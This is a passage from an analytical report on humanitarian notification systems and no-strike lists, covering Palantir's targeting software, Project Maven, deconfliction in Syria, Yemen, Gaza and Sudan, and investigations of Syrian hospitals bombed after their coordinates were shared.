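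AI is supposed to help with the missing entries. Target Workbench, another Palantir program, can scan drone footage, photographs, social media posts and reports from aid workers for signs of civilians. An engineer told the magazine that it could track "transient civilian presences" that users might otherwise miss. The official damage estimate leaves these civilians out. A user confirms or rejects each detection and can then include it in the collateral checks. In the example, the AI might detect children in a yard where the no-strike list shows an empty lot.

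This could be a real improvement, but the magazine describes only a demonstration at an exhibition, which doesn't show how many civilians the software would find in a war. Detecting children in the yard is a good reason to stop, but civilians may be indoors even when the software detects nobody. A planner who takes the lack of a detection as evidence that a building is empty could end up less careful than one without AI.

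Data added for civilian-protection checks can also help find targets. Palantir sees potential in adding mobile phone locations, which could show that a building is crowded, but also where a particular phone's owner sleeps.

Palantir's products provide at most the first of the three kinds of separation. The company's documentation page *Collateral Concern List* defines such a list as a distinct collection that users can consult while developing targets. But a Palantir brochure describes connecting the no-strike list to Target Workbench, where a board shows each target's progress through stages such as "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". The program also helps users decide where to look for targets. The protective data therefore has its own label, but the software and usually the people are the same as for targeting. This arrangement makes a warning more likely to reach the person preparing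 the strike, because it appears on the screen they are using, but it does very little to stop the other uses.

### When a better check leads to more strikes

The clearance effect depends on the harm per strike and the number of strikes. In the earlier example, a check halved the deaths per strike but the number of strikes tripled, so total deaths rose by half. If strikes had only doubled, total deaths would have stayed the same. The more a check reduces harm per strike, the more strikes can increase before total harm rises. A check that cut harm per strike by 80% would reduce total harm unless strikes increased at least fivefold.

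A check can add strikes by saving time or by changing what commanders are willing to approve. Defense Daily quotes the argument that a better damage model would "improve freedom of action" where planners had been overestimating civilian casualties. The argument includes the possibility that the model might reveal underestimates, in which case commanders should approve fewer strikes. The effect on the total number of strikes therefore depends on which error was more common. The official method favors approval, because planners at each level look for a version of the strike that will pass, and the Joint Chiefs told commands not to use the estimate as the sole reason for delaying an attack on a lawful target. Finding such a version can still save civilian lives if commanders would otherwise have bombed the depot with a larger weapon and hit the school.

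The number of strikes can also rise for reasons unrelated to the check. An army at the start of a major war will hit more targets than it did the month before, regardless of what software it uses.

The main reply to worries about the clearance effect is that slow targeting also leads to deaths. In the example of the army whose strikes rose from 10 to 30, the 20 extra strikes came with 10 extra deaths. The faster army would have saved lives overall if each extra strike prevented more than half a death on average, perhaps by destroying rockets before fighters could fire them at a town. This is quite possible, but an army that ranks its targets well strikes the most important ones first, so the extra 20 probably prevent less harm per strike than the original 10. The people a strike saved are also much harder to count than the people it killed.

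Houston Cantwell, a retired US Air Force general, gave the magazine an example in which waiting worked. In 2010 Cantwell was flying one of two F-16s escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when enemy forces in a town attacked the convoy. The rules allowed the pilots to bomb the buildings, but they held back because they feared killing civilians next door. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. Cantwell had judged that the enemy's fire was doing little damage. If vehicles had been burning, Americans could have died during those 15 minutes.

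David Deptula, the retired general who complained of 45-day approvals in Syria, would not use these tools in a war with China. He expects such a war to involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, many of them invasion forces or buried command posts with few civilians nearby. A Defense Department official disagreed, telling the magazine that speed puts civilians at much higher risk and that jamming could send weapons astray. If Deptula's view prevailed, the military would drop the checks in the war where it carried out the most strikes. Dropping them may be reasonable when the targets are ships in the Taiwan Strait, but it is harder to defend when the target is a railway junction in a Chinese city.

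### Project Maven's stated purpose

Project Maven is the usual example of a military AI project whose public description did not stay accurate. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to find objects and people in drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. Google supplied some of the early technology and in 2018 described its part as non-offensive. After its employees protested, Google decided that year not to renew the contract, and Palantir took over building a map that showed commanders all their information together.

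In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, who spent years reporting on the project. Manson recalls people saying publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but she believes the evidence shows it was intended for targeting from the start. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, had wanted Google to build a "Google Earth for war". Robert Work, then the deputy defense secretary, told Manson that the larger aim was autonomy, including a system that would identify targets and pair them with weapons.

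An early trial in Somalia shows why "non-offensive" was a weak description even of the image recognition. At first the software flickered on and off and marked so many things that analysts stopped using it. After adjustments, it found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. The software performs the same task, finding a person, whether an analyst uses the detection to protect a shepherd or to attack a fighter.

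By 2026, Palantir's Maven Smart System covered most of the steps from detecting a target to attacking it. Its map outlines possible targets in yellow, and friendly forces, hospitals, schools and other no-strike zones in blue. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available aircraft or weapons, order the strike and watch the result. The same interface shows information about civilian populations. In military exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. The smaller staff is more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people who might notice an error on the map.

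On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the system become a program of record, a formal programme with its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) reports that the change was due by the end of September. By that month every US regional and functional command was using the system, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics, supply and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

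The memo came nine days into the American air campaign against Iran. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Manson cautions that the first-day total is not necessarily due to AI, but adds that US Central Command credits AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to seconds. The totals do not measure how many strikes Maven made possible or how many civilians its map helped spare. AI's role in the Minab school strike remains unclear.

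Maven's history is good evidence that a supplier's description of its own part is a poor guide to the finished system. Google may have been sincere, but its promise could cover only what it supplied, and the promise lapsed in practice once Palantir took over. Google dropped its objections to weapons work in 2025, according to Manson.

Maven's history is weaker evidence that protective software tends to turn into targeting software, because Maven was never a civilian-protection project. Its purpose may not even have changed. Assaad and Dorsey call its move into targeting "intention creep", but if Manson is right, targeting was intended all along and the public description was misleading. The new legal review that Assaad and Dorsey want would catch creep, but not a purpose that officials had from the beginning and did not announce. To catch that, reviewers would have to look at what the software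 can do and what it connects to, regardless of how its sponsors describe it.

DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that the Pentagon declined to answer questions about how its commands use the system, citing operational security. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a protective check in Maven has stopped or changed a strike. The military may well be able to find out. People told Manson that the system tags every piece of data so that investigators can trace it later. Such records could show which warnings appeared before a strike and how the operator responded.

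## Studies of how aid groups tell armies where they are

Armies hold most of the records that could show how listing a site as protected affected a strike. Aid organisations are more open about their part in the process, and researchers have interviewed many of the people who fill in the notification forms. The published studies therefore cover notification fairly well but contain little about deconfliction, which is the military's part.

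### Seven steps in Syria

Armies have used the word "deconfliction" since the 1970s for keeping allied forces from hitting each other, according to *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction*. Aid workers had informal deconfliction systems by the early 2000s, and OCHA set up the first formal one in Libya in 2011. In OCHA's 2008 handbook, "notification" meant the minimum information that armed forces owe civilians and aid workers so that they can move safely. By 2015 the handbook described aid organisations informing the military instead, and most of the information has flowed that way since.

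In Syria, OCHA at first forwarded coordinates exactly as they arrived. Hamza's *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, a teaching case, reprints the findings of a UN Board of Inquiry, including the seven-step process that OCHA adopted in September 2019:

1. The aid organisation emails a standard form to a central address.
2. OCHA plots the coordinates and sends the map back.
3. The organisation confirms that the map is right.
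4. OCHA gives the notification a reference number.
5. OCHA sends it to the US-led coalition, Turkey and Russia, and to the American and Russian chairs of a diplomatic group on Syria. The organisation can ask OCHA to notify only some of them.
6. OCHA asks the recipients to acknowledge it.
7. The recipients acknowledge it.

Steps two and three catch accidental errors in the coordinates. An error of 0.01 degrees of latitude moves a hospital by about 1.1 kilometres on the map, and staff will probably notice if the map shows their hospital in a wheat field. But OCHA sends the map back to the people who supplied the coordinates, so these steps check the building's position, not whether it is still a hospital.

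Step five lets a hospital choose who reads its entry. Earlier, OCHA had shared locations inconsistently. The Board found that it had sent the coordinates of three centres in north-west Syria only to Russia, and the details of a refugee camp in Aleppo to the coalition and Turkey but not to Russia. The hospital's control is still limited, because if it agrees to notify Russia, it cannot stop Russia from telling the Syrian government. The Board wanted OCHA to notify the Syrian government directly unless an organisation objected on security grounds, which would at least have let hospitals know who had their coordinates.

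The acknowledgement in step seven shows only that a liaison office received an email, not that anyone put the coordinates on a planner's map. Chatham House stresses that armies need a system for passing notifications to the forces that plan and conduct operations, and cites the 2024 Israeli strike on World Central Kitchen vehicles in Gaza as an example of what can happen without one.

### What practitioners told researchers

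Brown University and the US Naval War College published the broadest study of these systems in 2022. It covers 13 systems that OCHA or USAID had run in 11 conflicts since 2011. The researchers reviewed eight guidance documents, held five focus groups with 29 practitioners in 2021, and interviewed 17 people separately. They chose people who already worked on notification. Most came from aid organisations and few from the military, and most were based in the United States, Europe and the Middle East.

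The 2022 study quotes none of the participants and seldom indicates how many held a given view. Much of what it reports about armies is what aid workers believe. But aid workers know firsthand how little information armies give them in return. They said that armies usually shared information only after an attack on a notified site.

Participants said that some aid workers associated the systems with physical protection, while some military actors valued them for building a common operating picture, a shared display of who and what is in an area. Such a display can help protect civilians, because a planner cannot avoid a clinic that is missing from it. The blue hospital symbols on Maven's map are part of such a display. But the military also uses the same display for every other purpose of the operation. An army might infer that a road is passable from a convoy notified for Tuesday, or where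 displaced people have gone from a cluster of new food distribution points. Neither inference is a misuse of the information unless the army's agreement with the aid organisations forbids it.

Some NGOs in Syria responded to attacks on notified sites by leaving the system, and others by deliberately submitting false information. A false location lets an organisation that expects its data to be used for attacks show that it took part without revealing where its hospital is. But a planner who wants to spare the hospital will spare the wrong building, and an attacker who hunts for listed sites may hit whoever lives at the false address. An officer who finds one false entry also has some reason to doubt the honest ones, and participants said the practice deepened armies' distrust of the system.

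Participants said armies often wondered whether a local charity was really an armed group in disguise, but the study found little evidence of this. The Norwegian Refugee Council (NRC) describes a different abuse, in which warring parties have placed important military equipment near notified sites so that the enemy would hesitate to strike it. Notifying armies of a hospital's location can therefore endanger it even if nobody uses that information to choose a target.

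All this makes Chatham House's precondition of good faith hard to apply. Participants in the 2022 study said that nobody could monitor whether a recipient was using the data to plan attacks. They judged armies by whether notified sites were still standing and how reliably acknowledgements arrived. This is weak evidence, because a charity with five sites could go years without being attacked even if the army never read its notifications.

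Aid agencies have sometimes decided in advance that sharing their movements was too risky. In Yemen, they chose not to use a notification system with the Houthis, the armed movement that holds the capital, partly out of concern that the Houthis might abuse the information. Instead, the agencies reminded the Houthis of their legal obligations.

In Somalia, aid agencies were less free to refuse. USAID ran the system alone and passed locations to US military planners. The US government, which might carry out airstrikes, was therefore also collecting the coordinates and funding many of the charities that supplied them. Participants said they felt pressure to sign up if USAID funded their work. They also worried that armed groups would accuse them of collaborating with the US military.

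### Yemen's list of 28,000 places

The list in Yemen grew to more than 28,000 objects, the most of any system Chatham House describes. It included cement factories and World Heritage Sites, and at times supermarkets, restaurants and hotels that UN staff were visiting. Gaza's list was much narrower, covering only places run by a humanitarian organisation that was highly confident they had no other use.

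Lists of sites grow because nobody wants to be responsible for shortening them. Senior UN officials fear blame if a bomb hits a site they removed, and NRC reports that aid organisations fear removal will make a site more vulnerable. Some armies also like long lists because they can cite the number of entries as proof of careful targeting, whether or not their planners use the lists.

Chatham House doubts that any army can meaningfully process tens of thousands of entries. This is only partly convincing, because software like Palantir's can handle 28,000 entries about as easily as 280. The hard part is checking them. At ten minutes per entry, one analyst working 40 hours a week would need more than two years to go through Yemen's list once, and many of the early checks would be out of date by the end.

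A narrower list is easier to keep accurate, and Chatham House would limit it to humanitarian premises and places that aid organisations directly control. The UN Board of Inquiry similarly recommended that OCHA accept particular buildings in refugee camps rather than whole camps. OCHA had notified the whole Aleppo camp, although Hamza records that an armed group had a strong presence there.

Chatham House's advice would leave a private bakery or a village school off the lists. The law still protects such places, and armies are supposed to find them through their own intelligence. But participants in the 2022 study feared that armies had come to rely on the lists instead. The advice therefore seems right for an army with good intelligence on civilian life and riskier for one without it.

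### What a deletion gives away

Keeping the list accurate means removing sites as well as adding them. This brings back the problem of the notified warehouse that fighters take over from a charity. If OCHA deletes only that entry, the army knows which building to look at. If OCHA removes 40 sites at once in a regular clean-up, an army that suspects one of them has a 1-in-40 chance of guessing which.

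The clean-up reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. If the list had 1,000 entries, a random guess beforehand would have been right one time in 1,000, so the clean-up has made the warehouse 25 times easier to find. The army may also be able to rule some sites out. If 30 of the 40 belonged to a charity that had publicly announced it was leaving the country, only ten would be left. And a drone crew inspecting five sites a day could cover all 40 in eight days.

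Waiting to remove sites also carries a risk. With a clean-up every three months, a warehouse taken over at a random time stays on the list for about six weeks on average. During that time a weapons store is listed as an aid warehouse, and if the army finds out, it may accuse the charity of shielding fighters. Monthly clean-ups would cut the average delay to about two weeks. But if sites fell out of use at the same rate, each clean-up would remove only about 13, which would make the guess easier.

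The charity has preserved its neutrality by casting suspicion on the other 39 buildings, which have nothing to do with the fighters. They may be empty, and the law still protects them, but a careless officer might take their deletion as permission to strike.

Automatic expiry could make it harder for an army to infer why a site has left the list. NRC advises organisations to settle with the warring party whether notifications expire or need renewal. If entries lapse after six months unless renewed, a lapse may mean that fighters have moved in, that a grant has ended or that someone forgot to renew. This works best if charities sometimes fail to renew sites they still use, because if they always renew them, a lapse is nearly as informative as a deletion. Temporary sites are easier. Gaza's system removes a food distribution point once the distribution is over, so the removal has an obvious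 innocent explanation.

### When a notice becomes a request for permission

Chatham House explains that once a state has agreed to a relief operation, aid organisations do not need authorisation for each journey, although the warring parties may set routes and times. In practice, the army's acknowledgement that it has been notified of a convoy has often come to serve as a permit.

In Yemen, permanent sites were added to the no-strike list only after the Saudi-led coalition had accepted them, according to The Global Observatory. Participants in the 2022 study said that aid workers could often pass checkpoints only with papers proving they had given notice of their journey, but that in other areas the same papers made them look like allies of the coalition, so some NGOs stayed away and others stopped giving notice. A 2022 evaluation of the aid effort in Yemen, cited by NRC, found that a lack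 of such proof had hampered movement in many cases, and recommended dropping notification where it was unnecessary.

The UN and some NGOs also contributed to this problem, because their own practices meant that an army could stop a convoy by not answering an email. In some countries the UN made notification part of its security rules, so its staff could not travel until the army had acknowledged the trip. In Syria, some NGO security managers were uncomfortable approving a journey before Russia had replied.

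The Board of Inquiry wanted OCHA to request acknowledgements consistently, because without them nobody knows whether the information arrived, while Chatham House warns against making them a requirement. OCHA could follow both by asking for a reply and letting convoys leave without one. But an official who lets a convoy leave without a reply will be held responsible if a drone hits the trucks, so most officials will probably wait for a reply.

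An army may have a good reason for refusing, such as a plan to fight on the road in question. Even the refusal reveals information, since "not tomorrow" suggests an operation is planned. This may partly explain why armies tell aid workers so little.

In Gaza, aid organisations must get permission from the Israeli authorities for many journeys. OCHA's *Gaza Humanitarian Access Snapshot* (2025) counts the movements they had to coordinate with those authorities in the first half of 2025. It classes a movement as "facilitated" if the authorities accepted the request and nothing impeded the convoy on the ground.

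| Period in 2025 | Planned | Facilitated | Impeded | Denied | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–18 January, before the ceasefire | 301 | 117 | 43 | 115 | 26 |
| 19 January–1 March, ceasefire | 151 | 49 | 7 | 70 | 25 |
| 2 March–18 May, total blockade | 555 | 170 | 28 | 337 | 20 |
| 19 May–30 June, after the blockade | 523 | 167 | 62 | 237 | 57 |

Over the six months, the authorities denied about half of the movements (759 of 1,530), and a third went ahead unimpeded. The share denied was 46% even during the ceasefire, but fewer journeys needed coordination then, and those that did probably went to more sensitive areas near Israeli troops. These figures measure access and don't show whether coordination made the convoys that travelled any safer.

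The denial rate was lower in early 2026, though the evidence covers only a few days. According to a UN update of 16 February 2026, just over half of nearly 50 coordinated movements between 6 and 11 February went ahead without obstruction, and the authorities denied five. Movements still needed permission. By July 2026 convoys had to follow one pre-approved route from the crossing into Gaza, according to the Logistics Cluster (2026), the UN-led group that coordinates aid transport. The group warns that the lack of an alternative route leaves convoys more exposed to looting.

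In March 2025 Israel also required international NGOs to share sensitive personal details of their Palestinian employees or face the end of their operations in Gaza and the West Bank. A charity can refuse to tell the army where a warehouse is and still use it, but it has much less power to limit the use of staff records when it could lose its access for refusing to hand them over.

### Direct contact, and practice in Ukraine and Sudan

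MSF and the ICRC deal directly with each warring party instead of using the systems that OCHA runs. MSF sends its coordinates only after it has negotiated its presence and sought assurances of safety. It notifies armed groups as well as states. It also marks its buildings with a red cross, a red crescent or its own logo, because fighters without aircraft have less use for coordinates.

Through direct contact, MSF knows whom it has told and already has a relationship with them when something goes wrong. A small local charity would struggle to do the same with every armed group in its area. Direct contact does not guarantee safety either. MSF had given the US Army the coordinates of its Kunduz hospital before US forces attacked it in 2015. The 2022 study left these arrangements out, and Chatham House does not compare their results with OCHA's, so the case for them rests mainly on reasoning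 rather than evidence of better results.

OCHA has mostly notified states because, as Chatham House explains, only states had conducted significant air operations. Cheap drones have weakened that reason. In Sudan, both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces use them, so a system that notified only the government would leave out a force that can hit a convoy from the air.

The 2022 study described Ukraine's system as covering only movements, but according to OCHA's *Civil-Military Coordination & Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)*, it now includes fixed sites and has an online portal. Reuters' *UN weighs moving Ukraine aid supplies underground after warehouse hits* (2026) reports that Russian strikes hit ten UN warehouses in the first eight and a half months of the year. Matthias Schmale, the UN's humanitarian coordinator in Ukraine, called the attacks deliberate. Reuters does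 not say whether the UN had shared the warehouses' locations through the system, so the attacks don't show whether notification protects aid sites.

The UN is considering moving supplies into underground bunkers. This would change what a notification reveals, because an attacker might not already know where a bunker is, as with Syria's cave hospitals. The UN would have to decide whether to share the bunkers' coordinates at all.

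Sharing a convoy's route in advance is standard practice in Sudan, according to a joint statement by the World Food Programme (WFP) and UNICEF. The statement concerned a June 2025 attack that killed five members of a convoy in North Darfur. On 30 August 2026, an aerial attack hit two WFP trucks outside Dilling, in South Kordofan. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that the trucks carried the agency's emblems and that the warring parties had received all the required notifications. The attack alone does not show that anyone used the notifications to find the trucks.

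The European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS) adds in its *Statement on Attack Against World Food Programme Convoy* that the parties required these notifications. This makes it hard to follow the advice to withhold information from an army that acts in bad faith, because a charity that distrusts one of the parties can keep its route secret only by breaking that party's rules or cancelling the journey.

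## Investigations of protected sites attacked after notification

Investigators can sometimes show that an air force bombed a hospital after receiving its coordinates, but it is much harder to show that receiving them led to the attack. The best evidence on both questions comes from Syria, mostly from the offensive that Syrian and Russian forces began in April 2019 against Idlib, the last opposition stronghold in the north-west.

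### The UN Board of Inquiry

In late July 2019, ten members of the UN Security Council asked Secretary-General António Guterres why the UN had not investigated attacks on notified sites. Two days later, Guterres set up a Board of Inquiry to investigate seven incidents. The Board dropped one, at a hospital in As-Suqylabiyah, because the hospital was neither on OCHA's list nor supported by the UN, according to UN News (2020). The Syrian government did not respond to requests for a visit, so the Board relied on witnesses, satellite images and information from aid organisations. The UN published a summary in April 2020 and kept the 185-page report confidential.

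Hamza reprints the summary's findings on four of the incidents, and an Associated Press story in The Garden Island, a Hawaiian newspaper, covers all six.

| Site | Attack in 2019 | Who had the coordinates from OCHA | Who struck, according to the Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school, Madiq Castle | 28 April | Nobody (not on the list) | Highly probable: Syrian government or its allies |
| Rakaya health centre | 3 May | Russia only, from January 2019 | Highly probable: Syrian government |
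| Kafr Nabutha health centre | 7 May | Russia only, from March 2018 | Plausible: Syrian government and its allies |
| Nayrab refugee camp, Aleppo | 14 May | US-led coalition and Turkey, from April 2018 | Probable: opposition groups or Hayat Tahrir al-Sham |
| Kafr Nobol surgical hospital | 4 July | Russia, from February 2018 | Highly probable: Syrian government or its allies |
| Ariha child protection centre | 28 July | Russia only, from September 2018 | Highly probable: Syrian government or its allies |

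The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, an advocacy group, listed five attacks as ones that it was "highly probable" the government or its allies had carried out. The correct number is four, because the Board called this only "plausible" for Kafr Nabutha. Even for those four, the Board said it lacked the evidence for a conclusive finding.

The Board found that the coordinates for Rakaya, Kafr Nabutha and Ariha were accurate. OCHA had sent them only to Russia, and the Board could not establish whether Syria ever received them. The strikes do not prove that Russia passed the coordinates to the Syrian air force. Russia and Syria were the only countries flying over the area, as Britain's UN ambassador pointed out at the time, so they would be the main suspects in any air strike there, whoever had the list. An air strike also hit the school, which was not on the list.

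OCHA had not sent the details of the Nayrab camp to Russia. The Board received no information that they had reached the opposition groups that probably fired on the camp, so those groups may not have known about the notification. The camp lay about 600 metres from a military airport, and a pro-government militia had a strong presence in both places. The attackers may have been aiming at either. The attack killed eleven people, five of them children, and was the only one of the six that caused any deaths.

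Two of the other sites were attacked more than once. A barrel bomb fell about 100 metres from the Rakaya centre on 1 May, and two days later an explosion 15 metres away damaged it. Barrel bombs are improvised and very inaccurate, so this pattern may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the strikes in Ariha, a town that had not been attacked before July 2019. On 27 July an air strike landed 50 metres from the child protection centre there, and the next day another landed two or three metres from its front. A bomb falling at random on a town of two square kilometres would have about a 0.4% chance of landing within 50 metres of a particular building. Two such strikes on consecutive days suggest that somebody was aiming at the centre or at something beside it, though the Board heard of no military site nearby.

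Human Rights Watch (2019) had called for the inquiry to determine whether anyone had exploited the notification system. The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre's *UN Fails to Acknowledge Own Failures in Hospital Attacks Inquiry* (2020) objects that the Board never took up that question, and that its advice to notify Syria directly would send more coordinates to a suspected attacker. Whether that advice was dangerous depends on the question the Board did not examine. If Syrian planners already knew where the hospitals were, formally notifying them would have added little risk and made it harder for Syria to deny that knowledge later.

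The Board also avoided naming Russia. According to The New York Times' *U.N. Inquiry Into Syria Bombings Is Silent on Russia's Role* (2020), the newspaper had already published strong evidence that a Russian plane bombed the school. The Kafr Nobol hospital, which most other accounts call Kafr Nabl, was bombed at least three times in 2019. The Board examined only the July attack, which the Times attributes to Syria, and not the attacks in May and November, which the Times attributes to Russia.

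### Twelve hours in May

The New York Times built its case against Russia from sources that the Board did not have or did not use. Its investigation, which SBS News republished as *12 Hours. Four Syrian hospitals bombed. Evidence reveals one culprit*, covers attacks on four hospitals on 5 and 6 May 2019. Reporters got the approximate time of each strike from witnesses, social media and the charities that supported the hospitals. They checked those times against logs kept by flight spotters, who warn civilians about approaching aircraft, and then against thousands of intercepted Russian air force radio transmissions.

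The evidence is most detailed for Nabad al Hayat, a surgical hospital that had recently moved into an underground complex on farmland after three attacks. At 2:32 p.m. on 5 May, a Russian ground controller read a pilot coordinates that matched the hospital's exact location. At 2:38 the pilot reported seeing the target, and the controller approved the strike. At 2:40 the pilot said he had "worked it". The charity recorded the strike in the same minute, and local journalists filmed three precision bombs going through the roof. The staff had left three days earlier because they expected an attack.

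Nobody had evacuated the hospital in Kafr Nabl, about five kilometres away. A doctor there said that four strikes hit it, starting at 5:30 p.m. and about five minutes apart. In the radio recordings, a pilot reports four releases at the same intervals. The attack killed one man at once and fatally injured his brother. When the other two hospitals were hit, spotters logged Russian jets overhead and pilots reported hitting their targets.

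This is strong evidence that Russian pilots bombed the four hospitals, because the times from witnesses, spotters and recordings match to within minutes. The evidence that all four were on OCHA's list is slightly weaker. The Times reports that they were, but The Century Foundation reproduces a list of attacks from Mohamad Katoub of the Syrian American Medical Society that marks the notified hospitals. One of the four, Al Amal Orthopedic Hospital, is not marked. Another charity may have submitted its coordinates without Katoub knowing, since several were doing so.

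In May 2024, survivors of the Kafr Nabl attack filed a complaint against Russia with the UN Human Rights Committee. *Russia's Attack on Kafr Nabl Surgical Hospital* (McAvoy and Murray, 2024) describes how the legal team prepared it. Investigators at Syrian Archive, which preserves online records of the war, examined 102 pieces of online material and traced four smoke plumes to the hospital and its immediate surroundings. They did not conclude from this that the attack was deliberate, because footage rarely shows an attacker's intent. The full filing argues that it was deliberate, using additional evidence from testimony, the pilot recordings and experts' assessments of the damage.

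The team chose Kafr Nabl partly because there was no obvious military target nearby and because it could attribute the attack to Russia. This was sensible for a legal case, but the case cannot show how often attacks on hospitals were deliberate. Human Rights Watch's *Targeting Life in Idlib* (2020) draws on interviews with 113 victims and witnesses of 46 attacks during the 11-month offensive. These attacks damaged 12 health facilities, among other sites. The researchers found no evidence of opposition fighters or equipment near any of the 46 attacks at the time, and no resident reported a warning. They too were documenting unlawful attacks rather than sampling all attacks.

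### What Russia and Syria answered

Russian officials said their air force carried out precision strikes only on "accurately researched targets", and called the accusations a lie. Syria's government also denied bombing hospitals. But in July 2019 it wrote to the UN that armed groups had taken over all the health facilities in Idlib and turned them into military posts, prisons and weapons stores. It counted 119 such hospitals. The letter makes the denial less believable, because a government that says it has not bombed any hospitals does not need to argue that they are legitimate targets.

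The letter was also wrong about at least some of the buildings. The Board found that the Rakaya centre was providing health care when the bomb fell. Physicians for Human Rights, otherwise scathing about the inquiry in *UN Probe into Syrian Hospital Attacks “Doomed from the Start”* (2020), welcomed its confirmation that all three medical facilities under investigation had been working. Opposition groups sometimes put military equipment close to civilian buildings, according to the UN human rights office. That might explain some strikes in Idlib, but when The Century Foundation reviewed Russian and Syrian statements in June 2019, neither government had offered evidence of it for particular hospitals.

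Russia had a better argument about the quality of the list. Vassily Nebenzia, its UN ambassador, said in September 2019 that Russian reconnaissance had found 12 false coordinates in July alone, some up to ten kilometres from the real site. *The UN Failed to Save Hospitals in Syria*, another New York Times investigation republished by Asharq Al-Awsat, found that some of Nebenzia's claims were false, but also that at least three relief groups had submitted wrong coordinates. One group, whose locations had been logged by a pharmacist, gave OCHA the wrong ones for 14 of its 19 sites, and OCHA did not notice for eight months.

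These errors weaken the list as legal evidence. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Hospital Attacks in Syria*, which sets out the complaint over Kafr Nabl, relies on Russia having received the hospital's coordinates. Lawyers would find that argument harder to make for a hospital whose listed coordinates pointed to a field.

### Did the attackers need the list?

Aid workers and officials have suggested that the attackers used the list to choose which hospitals to strike. The attackers could also have ignored the list, or already known the locations. More than one of these explanations may be true, since an air force could already know where some hospitals are and learn of others from OCHA.

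Errors in the list are the best way to find out whether the attackers used it. If a charity submits the wrong coordinates for a hospital and bombs fall at those coordinates, the attackers were very probably working from the list. If the bombs hit the hospital anyway, the attackers had other information. The Times found that a hospital was bombed in May 2019 even though the list gave the coordinates of an unrelated building about 765 metres to the north.

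This is good evidence against the simplest version of the accusation, but only for one hospital. It also does not rule out a subtler version, in which an analyst learns from the list that a hospital is in the area and sends a drone to find it. A search within a radius of 765 metres would cover only about 1.8 square kilometres.

The charity with 14 wrong entries could have provided a much better test. An investigator could compare satellite pictures of the 14 wrong locations with pictures of the real sites to see where the craters were. Craters in empty fields at the wrong locations would be strong evidence that the attackers had used the list to choose targets. The Times did not report such a comparison.

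The radio recordings might also help show whether coordinates were copied from a notification form. A form could give the coordinates of a hospital's gate, while an analyst with a drone picture would probably choose the middle of the roof. If the coordinates the controller read out for Nabad al Hayat matched those on its form to the last digit, copying would be likely. The Times reported only that they matched the hospital's exact location, which could have come from either an accurate form or a good drone picture.

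The timing of the attacks is weak evidence on whether the list prompted them. If it did, some hospitals should have been attacked soon after joining it. In the Board's cases, the attacks came between about three months (Rakaya) and 17 months (Kafr Nobol) after notification. But a truce had limited the fighting until April 2019, and an air force could have saved the coordinates for the next offensive.

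Most direct support for the accusation is testimony. Munzer al-Khalil, head of the Idlib Health Directorate, told the Times that the bombing became heavier and more precise after hospitals shared their coordinates. His account deserves some weight, but the bombing would probably have increased anyway. Many hospitals joined in 2018, and the major offensive came a year later. Comparing how often attackers hit listed and unlisted hospitals would be more informative, but published counts of bombed facilities known to be on the list range from at least 7 of 54 to at least 29 of 60.

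"Ignoring" the list could mean that nobody in the Russian military read it, or that officers read it and bombed the hospitals anyway. Nebenzia's complaint is evidence against the first possibility. If Russian reconnaissance checked the entries, as he said, somebody in the military had read the list and compared it with what was on the ground. Russia could know that an entry was ten kilometres off only if it knew where the real site was.

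The Times compiled 182 listed sites and found that Russian or Syrian attacks had damaged 27 of them since April 2019, all hospitals or clinics. If the attackers had simply been careless, they should have damaged other kinds of listed sites too. OCHA's head, Mark Lowcock, had told the Security Council in May that many listed sites other than hospitals had escaped attack.

The significance of this pattern depends on how many of the 182 sites were medical. If half were, the chance that 27 sites picked at random would all be medical is far below one in a million. If nine in ten were, the chance is about 5%. The share may well have been high, because the Times got much of its data from relief groups, some of which mainly supported hospitals. Even if the share was low, the pattern would show that the attackers were choosing hospitals, but not that they used the list to find them.

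There is better evidence that the attackers already knew the locations. The Times investigation cites a count by Physicians for Human Rights of 583 attacks on health care in Syria since 2011, 317 of them before Russia intervened in September 2015. OCHA started the notification system only in September 2014, so Syrian forces had been hitting hospitals for years without it. Syrian and Russian forces also kept hitting hospitals that were not on the system. Abyad reports that on 17 February 2020 Russian jets bombed two hospitals in Daret Ezzeh, 50 metres apart, that had both declined to share their coordinates. Less than three weeks earlier, an attack on Al-Shami hospital in Ariha, which had shared its coordinates, killed at least a dozen people.

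Repeat attacks also suggest that the list did not matter much. The list may have led Russian pilots to Kafr Nabl in May, but they did not need OCHA's email to find it again in November. The New York Times' *U.N. Query on Syria Hospital Bombings May Be Undermined by Russia Pressure* traces three strikes on 6 November to Russian aircraft, when the UN inquiry was already under way.

Nabad al Hayat is perhaps the hospital that the attackers are most likely to have found through the list, since it had recently moved underground. But it was treating more than 5,000 patients a month, or over 160 a day, and that many people arriving at farmland would have been hard to hide from a drone.

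The attackers probably knew where most hospitals were and bombed them whether or not they were on the list. The list may have helped them find or confirm a few less visible ones. Nobody outside the two militaries can rule this out, because the best evidence would be the target files recording where each set of coordinates came from. Lowcock asked Russia what it did with the information from OCHA, and Human Rights Watch reported in the summer of 2019 that Russia had not responded.

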